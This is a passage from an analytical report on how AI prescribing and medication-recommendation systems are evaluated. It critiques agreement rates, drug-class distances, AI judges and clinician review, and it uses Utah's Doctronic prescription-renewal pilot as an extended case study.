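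Researchers should also report the chance level. They can estimate it by shuffling the suggestions among the patients and recalculating the CCR. The shuffled suggestions contain the same drugs in the same proportions but were not made for the patients they are now assigned to. If a system scored 82% before shuffling and 75% afterwards, most of its score would come from suggesting common treatments under a lenient rule.

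These checks do not replace a clinician's judgement of the deviations. If the Baltimore test covered the full test set, it produced about 2,200 deviations, and clinicians could review a random sample of 200. If they accepted 80% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way. Counting only 80% of the deviations would lower the system's score from 82% to about 78%.

A sample of 200 is less informative about rare dangers. If the clinicians found no dangerous suggestions in it, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or some 33 of the 2,200. They should therefore read more of the deviations that involve high-risk drugs such as opioids. They should also read some of the suggestions that the CCR rejected, which might include good treatments that the hospital's doctors hadn't yet adopted.

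## Other rules for accepting a different drug

With the CCR, whether a different drug is acceptable depends on past patients. Researchers have also judged this using drug classifications, experts' lists, other AI models and clinicians. Suppose again that the doctor treating the man with back pain prescribed ibuprofen and a system suggests acetaminophen.

| Rule | Acetaminophen passes if | What the evaluator needs |
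|---|---|---|
| Drug class | it is close enough to ibuprofen in a drug classification | a table of drug codes |
| Expert list | experts listed it as a good choice for such a patient before the test | a list for each case or condition |
| AI judge | a second language model rates it as acceptable for him | instructions for the judge |
| Clinician review | a clinician who reads his record accepts it | a clinician's time for every case |

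### Distance between drug classes

The simplest class rule accepts any drug that has the same ATC code as the recorded one at a chosen level. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, measure how far apart two drugs are instead. They treat the ATC system as a tree that branches from broad groups into narrower classes. The distance between a recorded drug *y* and a suggested drug *k* is

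$$s(y,k)=1-\frac{\text{depth of the most specific class they share}}{D}$$

Here *D* is the depth of the tree, which is 4 because Gu and colleagues use level-4 codes. For example, metoprolol has the code C07AB and carvedilol has C07AG. The most specific class they share is C07A (beta blockers), at level 3, so their distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

| Recorded drug | Suggested drug | Most specific shared class | Distance |
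|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin (B01AB) | Enoxaparin (B01AB) | B01AB, the heparin group | 0 |
| Metoprolol (C07AB) | Carvedilol (C07AG) | C07A, beta blockers | 0.25 |
| Acetaminophen (N02BE) | Oxycodone (N02AA) | N02, painkillers | 0.50 |
| Metformin (A10BA) | Omeprazole (A02BC) | A, digestion and metabolism | 0.75 |
| Ibuprofen (M01AE) | Acetaminophen (N02BE) | none | 1 |

Gu and colleagues call this distance "severity", but it has little to do with how much a substitution could harm a patient. Heparin and enoxaparin have a distance of 0, so they count as interchangeable even under the strictest setting, although of the two only heparin is safe for patients with severe kidney impairment. Using all five ATC levels would raise their distance only to 0.2, still less than the 0.4 between metoprolol and carvedilol.

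The case of the man with back pain has the opposite problem. The ATC system groups ibuprofen with drugs for muscles and joints, and acetaminophen with drugs for the nervous system. The two are therefore as far apart as any two drugs can be, while oxycodone, an opioid, is half as far from acetaminophen. A rule that accepted distances of up to 0.5 would accept oxycodone in place of acetaminophen but reject ibuprofen.

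No adjustment to the tree would fix this completely, because the distance between two drugs is the same for every patient. Metoprolol and carvedilol, for example, are always 0.25 apart. Many people with heart failure could take either drug. But carvedilol can narrow the airways of someone with asthma, and major guidelines advise against it for such patients, as Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations*.

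### What the distance adds to a list of drugs

Gu and colleagues use the distance to decide how many drugs a system should suggest. A model scores each of 300 common drug classes for the patient, and every class above a cut-off goes on the list of suggestions. For each recorded class, they measure the distance to the closest class on the list, then average these distances. They choose the cut-off on 3,826 MIMIC-IV patients so that the average stays below a chosen tolerance, and test it on another 3,827.

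| Tolerance | Classes suggested per patient | Average distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 28.5 | 0.122 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| 0.25 | 16.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 | 0.661 |
| 0.35 | 11.7 | 0.347 | 0.522 | 0.551 |

The average distance stays just below the tolerance in all three rows, as intended. But the distance counts only what is missing from the list, so adding an unnecessary drug does not increase it. Suggesting all 300 classes would give a perfect distance of 0. Suggesting the same 28 most common classes to every patient, without using any information about the patient, gives 0.215, which is better than the 0.244 in the middle row.

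Most of the recorded drugs that the lists missed had no close substitute on them. With a tolerance of 0.25, the lists miss about 34% of the recorded classes. The average distance over all recorded classes is 0.244, so the missed ones are on average about 0.72 from their closest match (0.244/0.339).

An average can also hide one bad miss. If a patient has eight recorded drugs, and the list contains seven of them but nothing related to the eighth, the average distance is only 0.125. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested averaging only the quarter of each patient's drugs with the largest distances, which gives 0.5 in this example. Keeping this average below 0.25 required lists of 41 classes per patient instead of 16, and precision fell to 0.24.

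Gu and colleagues report that, for lists of about the same length, simply taking each patient's 16 highest-scoring classes gave a slightly smaller average distance (0.221) than their method did. When they tried a distance that depends on how many drugs each class contains, pairs that had all been 0.25 apart ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They write that none of these distances "measure clinical harm", and they leave the comparison with clinicians' judgements to future work.

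### Lists that experts fix in advance

Experts can tailor a list of acceptable drugs to each patient. In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) prepared 50 written cases of bipolar depression. Bipolar experts named the five best next drugs for each case and five that would be poor choices or contraindicated. The researchers then gave the same cases to a language model.

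This gives two scores, one for choosing good drugs and one for avoiding bad ones. As long as the evaluator reports both scores, suggesting a good drug can't make up for suggesting a dangerous one. Because the experts choose before they see the model's answers, a fluent explanation can't lead them to accept a drug they would otherwise have rejected.

Later work suggests that the second score is needed. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that GPT-4 often chose suitable antidepressants but also included poor or contraindicated options in many evaluations. Giving models the text of a guideline substantially improved their choices for bipolar disorder, but some were still inappropriate. Of the review's 14 studies of clinical decision support, 13 used written cases, so they provide little evidence of how such lists would work with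 real patients' incomplete notes.

The number of drugs a model may suggest affects both scores. Suppose doctors use 25 drugs for a condition, and experts list five as good and five as bad. A model that picks one drug at random has a 20% chance of picking a good one. If it picks five at random, it has a 71% chance of including at least one good drug and the same chance of including at least one bad one. The other 15 drugs are on neither list, and the evaluator has to decide before the test how to count them.

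Jiang and colleagues checked their system's suggestions against two existing lists that apply to many patients. The American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria list drugs that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. The STOPP/START criteria list drugs that older patients should usually avoid (STOPP) and drugs they should usually receive (START). Compared with RETAIN, an older program, the system suggested drugs flagged by the Beers Criteria 61% less often, triggered 58% fewer STOPP warnings, and covered 34% more of the treatments recommended in START.

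The checks against the Beers and STOPP/START criteria are more convincing than the system's low rate of drug interactions. The system's final step removes interacting drugs using the same database that Jiang and colleagues use to count them, whereas the criteria come from other sources. But Jiang and colleagues report only relative changes, so both programs could still be violating the criteria often.

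A system can also avoid the drugs on a forbidden list by suggesting very little. When Jiang and colleagues removed the copy of the model that criticises proposals, the rate of drug interactions fell to zero because the system cautiously suggested only a few drugs, which didn't cover the patients' illnesses. Its Jaccard score fell by 40%. The START criteria help because they penalise missing treatments.

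Guidelines can also contradict one another. Jiang and colleagues examined the 23 patients whose recorded prescriptions their system matched worst and found that guidelines conflicted for six of them, for example over whether to give benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) to a patient with delirium. An evaluator who used only one of the guidelines would have marked some defensible choices as errors.

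### AI judges

Another language model can rate thousands of suggestions without anyone preparing a list. Jiang and colleagues asked GLM-5 and GPT-4o to rate five systems' prescriptions from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows the average ratings for safety and overall acceptability.

| System | Safety (GLM-5) | Safety (GPT-4o) | Overall (GLM-5) | Overall (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' system | 4.11 | 3.50 | 4.56 | 4.40 |
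| RETAIN | 3.22 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| LEAP | 2.89 | 3.00 | 2.78 | 3.00 |
| GAMENet | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.12 | 3.20 |
| SafeDrug | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 3.10 |

In the published ratings, both judges, GLM-5 and GPT-4o, put Jiang and colleagues' system first on all six qualities, but they often differ on the order of the other systems. On safety, for example, GLM-5 puts RETAIN second and GPT-4o puts it last. The paper's appendix nevertheless states that the two judges ranked the systems identically on every quality.

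The ratings may also cover far fewer than the 100 patients Jiang and colleagues mention. All 30 of GPT-4o's averages are exact to one decimal place, as averages over ten patients would be. GLM-5's averages for each system are, after rounding, all multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth. This pattern would be extremely unlikely with 100 patients. If each judge rated only about ten patients, RETAIN ranks last on safety because of one point on one patient.

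GLM-5 was also the model inside the winning system, so it was partly evaluating its own output. Jiang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's similar evaluation reduces this concern, and it does make GLM-5's bias towards its own output a less likely explanation for the system's first place. But two language models can make the same mistakes about what counts as a good prescription, since they have learned from much of the same kind of text.

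The ratings GAMENet received are a reason to worry about this. GAMENet gave nearly every patient the same 25 drugs, whether they had HIV or heart failure, but GLM-5 still placed it second for overall acceptability and GPT-4o joint second. Neither judge could easily have detected the repetition if it rated one patient at a time, but a list that barely changes between patients should also fit many of them badly.

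Two AI judges can agree with each other completely and still accept most of the suggestions that clinicians would reject. Suppose clinicians would reject 20 out of 100 suggestions, and both judges reject the same five of those 20 and accept everything else. The judges agree with each other 100% of the time, and each agrees with the clinicians 85% of the time, but both miss 15 of the 20 bad suggestions. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the clinicians 80% of the time.

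To test an AI judge, researchers need clinicians to rate some of the same suggestions. Jiang and colleagues didn't do this. But clinicians can disagree in their ratings, as the three urologists did in the audit described earlier.

There is also some evidence that automatic scores and people's ratings can move in opposite directions. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on prescriptions for 100 invented patients, with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised every model's accuracy score. But two raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval, gave two of the models lower average ratings with retrieval on all five qualities they assessed.

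That experiment compared people's ratings with an accuracy score, not with an AI judge's ratings, so an AI judge might have followed the raters more closely. A direct test would have clinicians rate a few hundred suggestions and measure how many of the ones they rejected the judge also rejected. Most suggestions may be easy to accept, so the overall agreement rate could be high even if the judge accepted many of the suggestions that clinicians rejected.

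### One cardiologist and a panel of five

Two studies of GPT-4 show how much the result depends on whether clinicians make their own recommendations or review the model's. *A Retrospective Comparison of Medication Recommendations Between a Cardiologist and ChatGPT-4* (Al Tibi, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) found that only 10.2% of medication changes matched between the two. In Hao and colleagues' study, five cardiologists approved 86.9% of GPT-4's suggestions. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, but the contrast between the two methods is still useful.

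Al Tibi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the recorded conditions, medicines and lab results of 40 patients with high blood pressure at a clinic in rural Georgia. GPT-4 proposed drugs to stop, start, increase or decrease, and the researchers compared these changes with the ones the clinic's cardiologist had made. This was an exact match test, since nobody asked the cardiologist whether GPT-4's different suggestions were reasonable.

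GPT-4 proposed 102 changes and the cardiologist made 49. Al Tibi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 10.2% match rate, but it is consistent with 14 shared changes out of 137 distinct ones (49 + 102 − 14). If that is how they calculated it, GPT-4 found 14 of the cardiologist's 49 changes, or 29%. Even if it had found all 49, the match rate would have been only 48%, because GPT-4 would still have suggested 53 changes the cardiologist didn't make.

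The case of a 70-year-old man with diabetes, whose blood sugar and cholesterol had both got worse, shows why GPT-4 and the cardiologist differed. Both added a diabetes drug. The cardiologist also added vitamin D and omega-3 because he preferred higher levels than the patient had, although other doctors might have found the patient's levels sufficient. GPT-4 suggested a cholesterol drug, but the cardiologist wanted to see first whether a better diet and lower blood sugar would help. GPT-4 also suggested stopping the allergy medicine Zyrtec because the chart didn't mention any allergies, but the cardiologist knew that the man had them.

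Exact match counts all these differences against GPT-4, although a reviewer might have accepted the cholesterol drug.

Hao and colleagues combined five heart conditions with five other illnesses to make 25 scenarios, instead of using patient records, and asked AI for the top ten drugs for each. In a typical prompt, they wrote only that a patient had hypertension and diabetes. They repeated each prompt ten times. Five cardiologists in Taiwan independently sorted the suggested drugs into four categories, and the majority vote determined each drug's category.

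| Cardiologists' verdict | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High priority: a first choice | 2,301 (85.1%) | 2,521 (86.9%) |
| Maybe useful | 218 (8.1%) | 225 (7.8%) |
| Not useful | 156 (5.8%) | 102 (3.5%) |
| Contraindicated | 30 (1.1%) | 53 (1.8%) |
| All suggestions | 2,705 | 2,901 |

The 86.9% includes only first-choice drugs. If drugs that might be useful were also accepted, GPT-4's rate would be 94.7%. GPT-4's approval rate was slightly higher than GPT-3.5's, but it also suggested contraindicated drugs more often, which a single approval rate would not show. For example, it suggested dabigatran, a blood thinner, for patients with an irregular heartbeat and end-stage kidney disease.

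The panel's task was much easier for a model than the one in Georgia. Many drugs are sensible for hypertension with diabetes, and GPT-4 could list ten. It didn't have to decide whether a particular person needed a new drug, which one, or at what dose. Even so, the cardiologists agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.54 (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters).

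The panel was also efficient. GPT-4 repeated itself so often that its 2,901 suggestions contained only about 350 different combinations of a drug and a scenario. The cardiologists could rate each combination once, and the researchers could reuse the verdicts, as with an expert list. That works only when many patients have the same description. With real records, almost every suggestion would need a new judgement.

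### Medication reviews in the NHS

Clinicians can also check whether a system correctly identified the problem. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the coded records of 277 patients from the north-west of England and asked it to find problems with their medicines and propose what to do. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for public download in August 2025. A clinician with expertise in medication safety checked each answer.

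Normand and colleagues first considered using the health records as the reference standard. They looked at medication reviews by the patients' own practices. Patients' medicines changed within three months of 30.8% of the reviews that recorded a problem and 30.2% of those that recorded none, so the records couldn't show which patients had needed a change.

The clinician found problems in 206 of the 277 patients. The table shows how the model did on those 206 as the standard gets stricter.

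| Standard | Patients who meet it | Share of 206 |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags a problem | 206 | 100% |
| It also gets all the problems right | 121 | 59% |
| Its proposed action is also at least partly right | 117 | 57% |
| Its proposed action is also fully right | 71 | 34% |

All four rates describe the same answers. The first is easy to achieve, because a program that flagged every patient would also get 100%. The model did better than such a program, since it left 59 of the 71 patients without problems unflagged. Adding these 59 to the 71 fully correct answers gives 130 of 277, the 46.9% that Normand and colleagues report as the overall share of fully correct answers.

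Many of the errors would be hard to find by comparing drug names. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The model treated this as a duplicate prescription and advised stopping the smaller tablet. For a 76-year-old woman with memory problems, it correctly recommended stopping amitriptyline, but at once instead of by reducing the dose gradually. A test that compared only the final list of drugs would have marked the amitriptyline answer correct.

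The model also advised restarting four kinds of heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier. Each drug fits the guidelines for her heart disease, so all four might well have been on an expert list of acceptable drugs for that disease. The clinician considered them inappropriate for someone at her stage of life.

Only 25 of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues identified were factual mistakes, such as being wrong about what a medicine contains. The others came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, acting without enough information, misunderstanding how the NHS works, or proposing unsafe steps towards a sensible goal. A clinician judged that following the advice would have caused no harm or mild harm in most cases, and could have caused severe harm in one.

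The clinician saw the model's answer before judging the patient, which may have made that answer seem more reasonable. Normand and colleagues estimated this effect by running the model again. The model repeated its answer 96.4% of the time when it had flagged a patient the first time, but only 62.9% of the time when it had found no problem. From these rates, they would have expected the model and the clinician to agree on whether there was a problem for about 88% of patients, but the two agreed for 95.7%. The difference of about eight percentage points is a rough estimate, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer biased the clinician towards it.

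The study also used only one clinician, so it can't show how often another would have reached the same verdict. Normand and colleagues explain that few people had permission to see the data and that having several clinicians judge every patient independently would have required a much smaller study.

They did automate the scoring for further tests. A language model turned the clinician's comments into a list of correct problems and actions for each patient, and an AI judge compared new answers with that list. This is a sensible compromise, because the judge doesn't have to decide what good treatment is. The judge was also consistent. Its scores varied about a fifth as much as the model's answers did from run to run. But it could still make the same mistake every time, and the list carries over any errors the clinician made.

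The AI judge's scores were lower than the clinician's. A score based on the clinician's ratings averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The AI judge gave the same model an average of 0.46 over ten new runs. The two scores use different formulas, and the clinician saw only the first answers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the judge.

### Rating the doctor's choice as well

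All the studies above judged only the AI system's suggestions. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of an AI program's recommendations with that of physicians' at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Patients first answered the program's questions in a chat, and the program made recommendations. A physician then saw the patient and made the final decision. The study covered 461 visits by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, according to HealthDay's *AI Recommendations More Often Better Quality for Virtual Care Visits*.

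Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reports that experts rated the AI recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions and, where the two differed, more often gave the AI recommendation the better rating. ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* reports that the program was also better than the physicians at spotting opportunities to follow guidelines.

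Exact match would have reversed this result, because it uses the physician's decision as the reference standard and would have counted every visit where the experts preferred the AI recommendation as an AI error. A rule that rates only the AI system could have accepted those recommendations, but it couldn't have shown that they were better than the physician's decisions. Rating both the AI system and the physician also allows a fair comparison of their error rates.

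The physicians had access to the AI recommendations, so the study didn't compare the AI program with physicians working alone. The researchers couldn't tell whether the physicians had read the recommendations. Doing so may have narrowed the gap in quality if physicians copied good advice, or widened it if they followed bad advice. The physicians could also learn more from the patient after the program made its recommendation, so some differences may reflect new information.

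Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* reports that K Health, which runs the clinic with Cedars-Sinai, funded the study. That is a good reason for another team to repeat it, preferably with raters who can't tell which recommendation came from the physician and with physicians who haven't seen the program's answer.

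## Agreement rates as safety evidence in Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah is using agreement rates to help decide how much prescribing an AI system may do without a doctor. In the state's pilot with the company Doctronic, a system built on language models handles requests to renew prescriptions. No other US state had approved such a program, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, but KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that it went live in December.

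Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in their health. The system also looks up their dispensing records. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal, or escalates the request to a physician. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

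The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it is sent, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. One of the contract's benchmarks is how often the physicians agree with the AI system, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase.

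### Where the 99.2% comes from

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its contract with the state, cites a study of 500 urgent care visits in which the system's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the company arrived with "statistics on how good their product had been". The state also consulted independent doctors and pharmacists before it agreed to the pilot.

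The study is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025). Hayat and colleagues all own equity in Doctronic. In the visits they studied, from March 2025, each patient first chatted by text with Doctronic's system, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note before seeing the patient by video. Afterwards, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compared the system's note with the clinician's and rated the two treatment plans consistent for 496 of the 500 patients.

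Under GPT-4's very relaxed instructions, two plans could differ in "specific medications, dosages, or techniques" as long as the overall approach was similar. One example of a consistent pair is ibuprofen 600 mg three times a day and naproxen 500 mg twice a day. A plan could also pass if it contained everything in the other plan plus more, or if it called for a test before the same treatment. Hayat and colleagues don't report how often both plans named the same drug, so the exact match rate is unknown.

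| What GPT-4 compared | Visits that agreed |
|---|---|
| The first diagnosis in each note | 405 (81.0%) |
| Any of the system's top four diagnoses with the clinician's | 477 (95.4%) |
| The treatment plans | 496 (99.2%) |

In at least 19 visits, the treatment plans passed even though none of the four diagnoses did. Hayat and colleagues explain that some clinicians recorded only a symptom as the diagnosis.

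The paper's sample notes show how easily a plan could pass. For a 66-year-old woman with a sore throat and a white coating, the system proposed an antifungal drug if tests confirmed thrush, penicillin if they showed strep throat, and ibuprofen for the pain. The clinician diagnosed thrush and prescribed the antifungal, and GPT-4 judged the plans consistent. The same plan would probably have passed if the clinician had diagnosed strep throat and prescribed penicillin. Covering several diagnoses raises agreement, just as listing more drugs raises recall.

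In another visit, the clinician decided to treat a 41-year-old woman for strep throat immediately. The system had rated a virus as more likely and proposed amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep. The plan section of the clinician's note doesn't list a drug and records only that the clinician reviewed the "plan of care from intake" with the patient. The intake was almost certainly the system's own note. GPT-4 counted this as agreement, although it had little to compare the system's plan with except a reference to that same plan. Hayat and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 notes were like this.

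GPT-4 also wrongly marked some plans as inconsistent. It did this for a man with trouble swallowing, even though both notes called for an endoscopy and omeprazole.

People did less of the judging than GPT-4. A physician read the 97 pairs of notes in which GPT-4 found different first diagnoses, and preferred the system's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9. In the rest, the diagnoses were actually the same or the physician couldn't choose. The physician could usually tell which note came from the system. Hayat and colleagues also had people check a random selection of GPT-4's judgements, but they don't report the results.

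They acknowledge that seeing the system's note first may have made the clinicians more likely to choose its plan, and that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". In the Cedars-Sinai study by Zeltzer and colleagues, the AI program also came first, but its recommendations matched the physicians' in 56.8% of visits, according to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*. The two studies tested different programs on different patients, so the scoring rules may explain only part of the gap.

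Doctronic's own website overstates the result. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that "board-certified clinicians agreed" with the system's plans in 99.2% of cases, but GPT-4 decided whether the clinicians and the system agreed. Doctronic's *Moles vs. Birthmarks* takes the figure to mean that the system's recommendations "match what human doctors would prescribe", but the figure can't show this because the rule for agreement accepts naproxen in place of ibuprofen.

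None of this evidence is about renewals. The most common problems in the 500 visits were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, for which a clinician has to choose a new treatment, something the pilot doesn't allow the system to do. A renewal instead depends on whether a patient who has taken a drug for months or years should keep taking it.

### The first five months

The state published its first results on actual renewals in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new lab work. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. After a second physician reviewed that 9%, at least one of the two physicians had considered 97% of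 the recommended renewals appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Physicians' verdict | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First reviewer objected, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
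| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

These results are more informative than the 99.2%, because physicians judged real renewals and the decision was yes or no. They also suggest that the system can distinguish requests that physicians would renew from those they would not. If "overly cautious" means that a renewal would have been fine, the first reviewers would have renewed 742 of the 1,000 prescriptions (655 + 87). A program that recommended every renewal would therefore have agreed with them in 74% of cases, while Doctronic's system agreed in 85% (655 + 193).

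But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were reviewing the system's recommendations rather than deciding independently. In the NHS study of medication reviews, Normand and colleagues estimated that seeing the model's answer raised agreement by about eight percentage points. A similar effect here would account for much of the 11-point advantage.

The sample was also small. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, but the pilot was still in its first phase, which the contract limits to 250 patients. If each patient had made one request, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first reviewers would have objected to 16 of those, and about five would have remained in dispute after the second review. The margin of error on the 91% would be about four points either way. There may have been more cases, since some patients renewed several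 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes the limit as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

### Why "either reviewer" raises the score

The 91% comes from a strict rule, under which the system's decision has to match the first reviewer's. The 97% comes from a relaxed one. If the first reviewer approves a share *a* of the renewals, and the second approves a share *r* of those the first objected to, then

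$$\text{either-reviewer rate}=a+(1-a)\,r$$

With *a* = 0.91 and a result of 0.97, *r* is 0.06/0.09, so second reviewers overturned about two thirds of the objections (59% to 74%, allowing for rounding in the published percentages). The second term can't be negative, so a second review can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The second reviewers did not receive the approved renewals, where they might have found problems that the first reviewer missed.

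The missing half can be estimated by assuming that second reviewers read every case and applied the same standards as the first. Second reviewers approved 6% of all renewals after the first reviewer had objected, so under this assumption they would also have objected to about 6% of all renewals after the first reviewer had approved them.

| Rule | Recommended renewals that pass |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers approve | about 85% (estimated) |
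| First reviewer approves | 91% |
| Either reviewer approves | 97% |

A second opinion is still useful because some of the first reviewers' objections are probably needless, and counting them all against the system would underrate it. But the objections weren't just noise, or second reviewers would have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals, the same rate as for renewals in general, instead of two thirds.

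The reviewers' information also matters, because they judged each renewal on what the system had gathered. A memo on the pilot from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a dispensing record lacks, including lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent appointments.

Suppose the man with back pain asks the system to renew his ibuprofen, which is on the pilot's list. A recent blood test showed that his kidneys are failing, which ibuprofen could make worse, but nobody has told him yet. The first reviewer asks for a kidney test, and the second considers the renewal fine without one. The case counts against the system under the strict rule but as a success under the either-reviewer rule. If neither reviewer had asked about his kidneys, it would have counted as a success under both rules.

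### The licensing board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April 2026. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, in which a clinician adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. Without one, patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

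Other groups took up the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the state in May that renewals can't safely be treated as low-risk administrative work. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the board's letter the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating "at the standard of care". It added that the system has to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies every time, and invited the board to examine the agreement rates between the system and the physicians.

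The reply is a good defence of the first phase, when a physician can stop a bad renewal, but a weaker defence of the third, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. By then, the case for the system's safety will depend heavily on the agreement rates and incident reports from the earlier phases.

The state has three further pieces of evidence. First, in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, officials write that reviewers agree with the system "as often as they agree with each other". The slides give no numbers, but the estimate above supports the claim. If both reviewers would approve 85% of the recommended renewals and both would object to 3%, they would agree with each other 88% of the time, compared with 91% for the first reviewer and the system. This is reassuring if the reviewers are careful, but reviewers who all tend to approve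 renewals without checking for missing lab results will also agree with one another and with the system.

The state also reports that the disagreements were mostly minor. Doctronic graded them on a published risk scale, and all the cases it had reported after about three months were between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These grades add a measure of severity that an agreement rate lacks, but they cover only cases in which a physician noticed something to disagree about.

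Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. This is little evidence of how the system would perform alone, because physicians were checking every renewal and a few hundred cases are too few to rule out rare harm.

### Changes to the pilot and new approvals

The state has since tightened some of the rules. Its May memo recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone, such as requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a physician after about 90 days. These proposals followed public comments about particular drugs by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. A single agreement rate for all 190 drugs could easily have hidden a problem with one of them.

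The memo also recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or book a free video appointment, but not require access to the records, because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. It notes that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions without full records, but also that missing information matters most for the long-term conditions the pilot covers.

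Doctronic may also change the system itself. In the first five months, reviewers considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the state's AI office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic loosens the criteria, the 91% will no longer describe the system in use. The additional renewals would come from cases the system now escalates, so physicians would need to check them again.

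An outside evaluation could answer some of these questions. The state has started an independent review of the reported data, and Doctronic told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. In the most useful evaluation, physicians from outside the company would have access to each patient's full record and decide on the renewal before seeing the system's recommendation.

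In October 2026, Utah extended the approach beyond renewals by approving a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new healthcare pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

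Unlike a renewal, an initial prescription involves choosing a drug, so evaluators will again have to decide which alternatives count as agreeing.

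## What agreement leaves out about patient harm

Agreement rates are plausible evidence of safety because doctors mostly prescribe safe drugs, and a system that agrees with doctors should mostly suggest safe drugs too.

A high agreement rate indicates that an AI's prescribing suggestions are safe only if several conditions hold. The treatments that the scoring rule accepts must have been safe for the patients who received them and must also be safe for the new patient. The suggestions that the rule rejects must be mostly harmless, and future patients must resemble the ones in the test. Measuring agreement doesn't test any of these conditions.

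### Agreement and harm can come apart

Suppose again that a doctor prescribed ibuprofen for the man with back pain. The system's suggestion can be safe or harmful whether it agrees with that prescription or differs from it.

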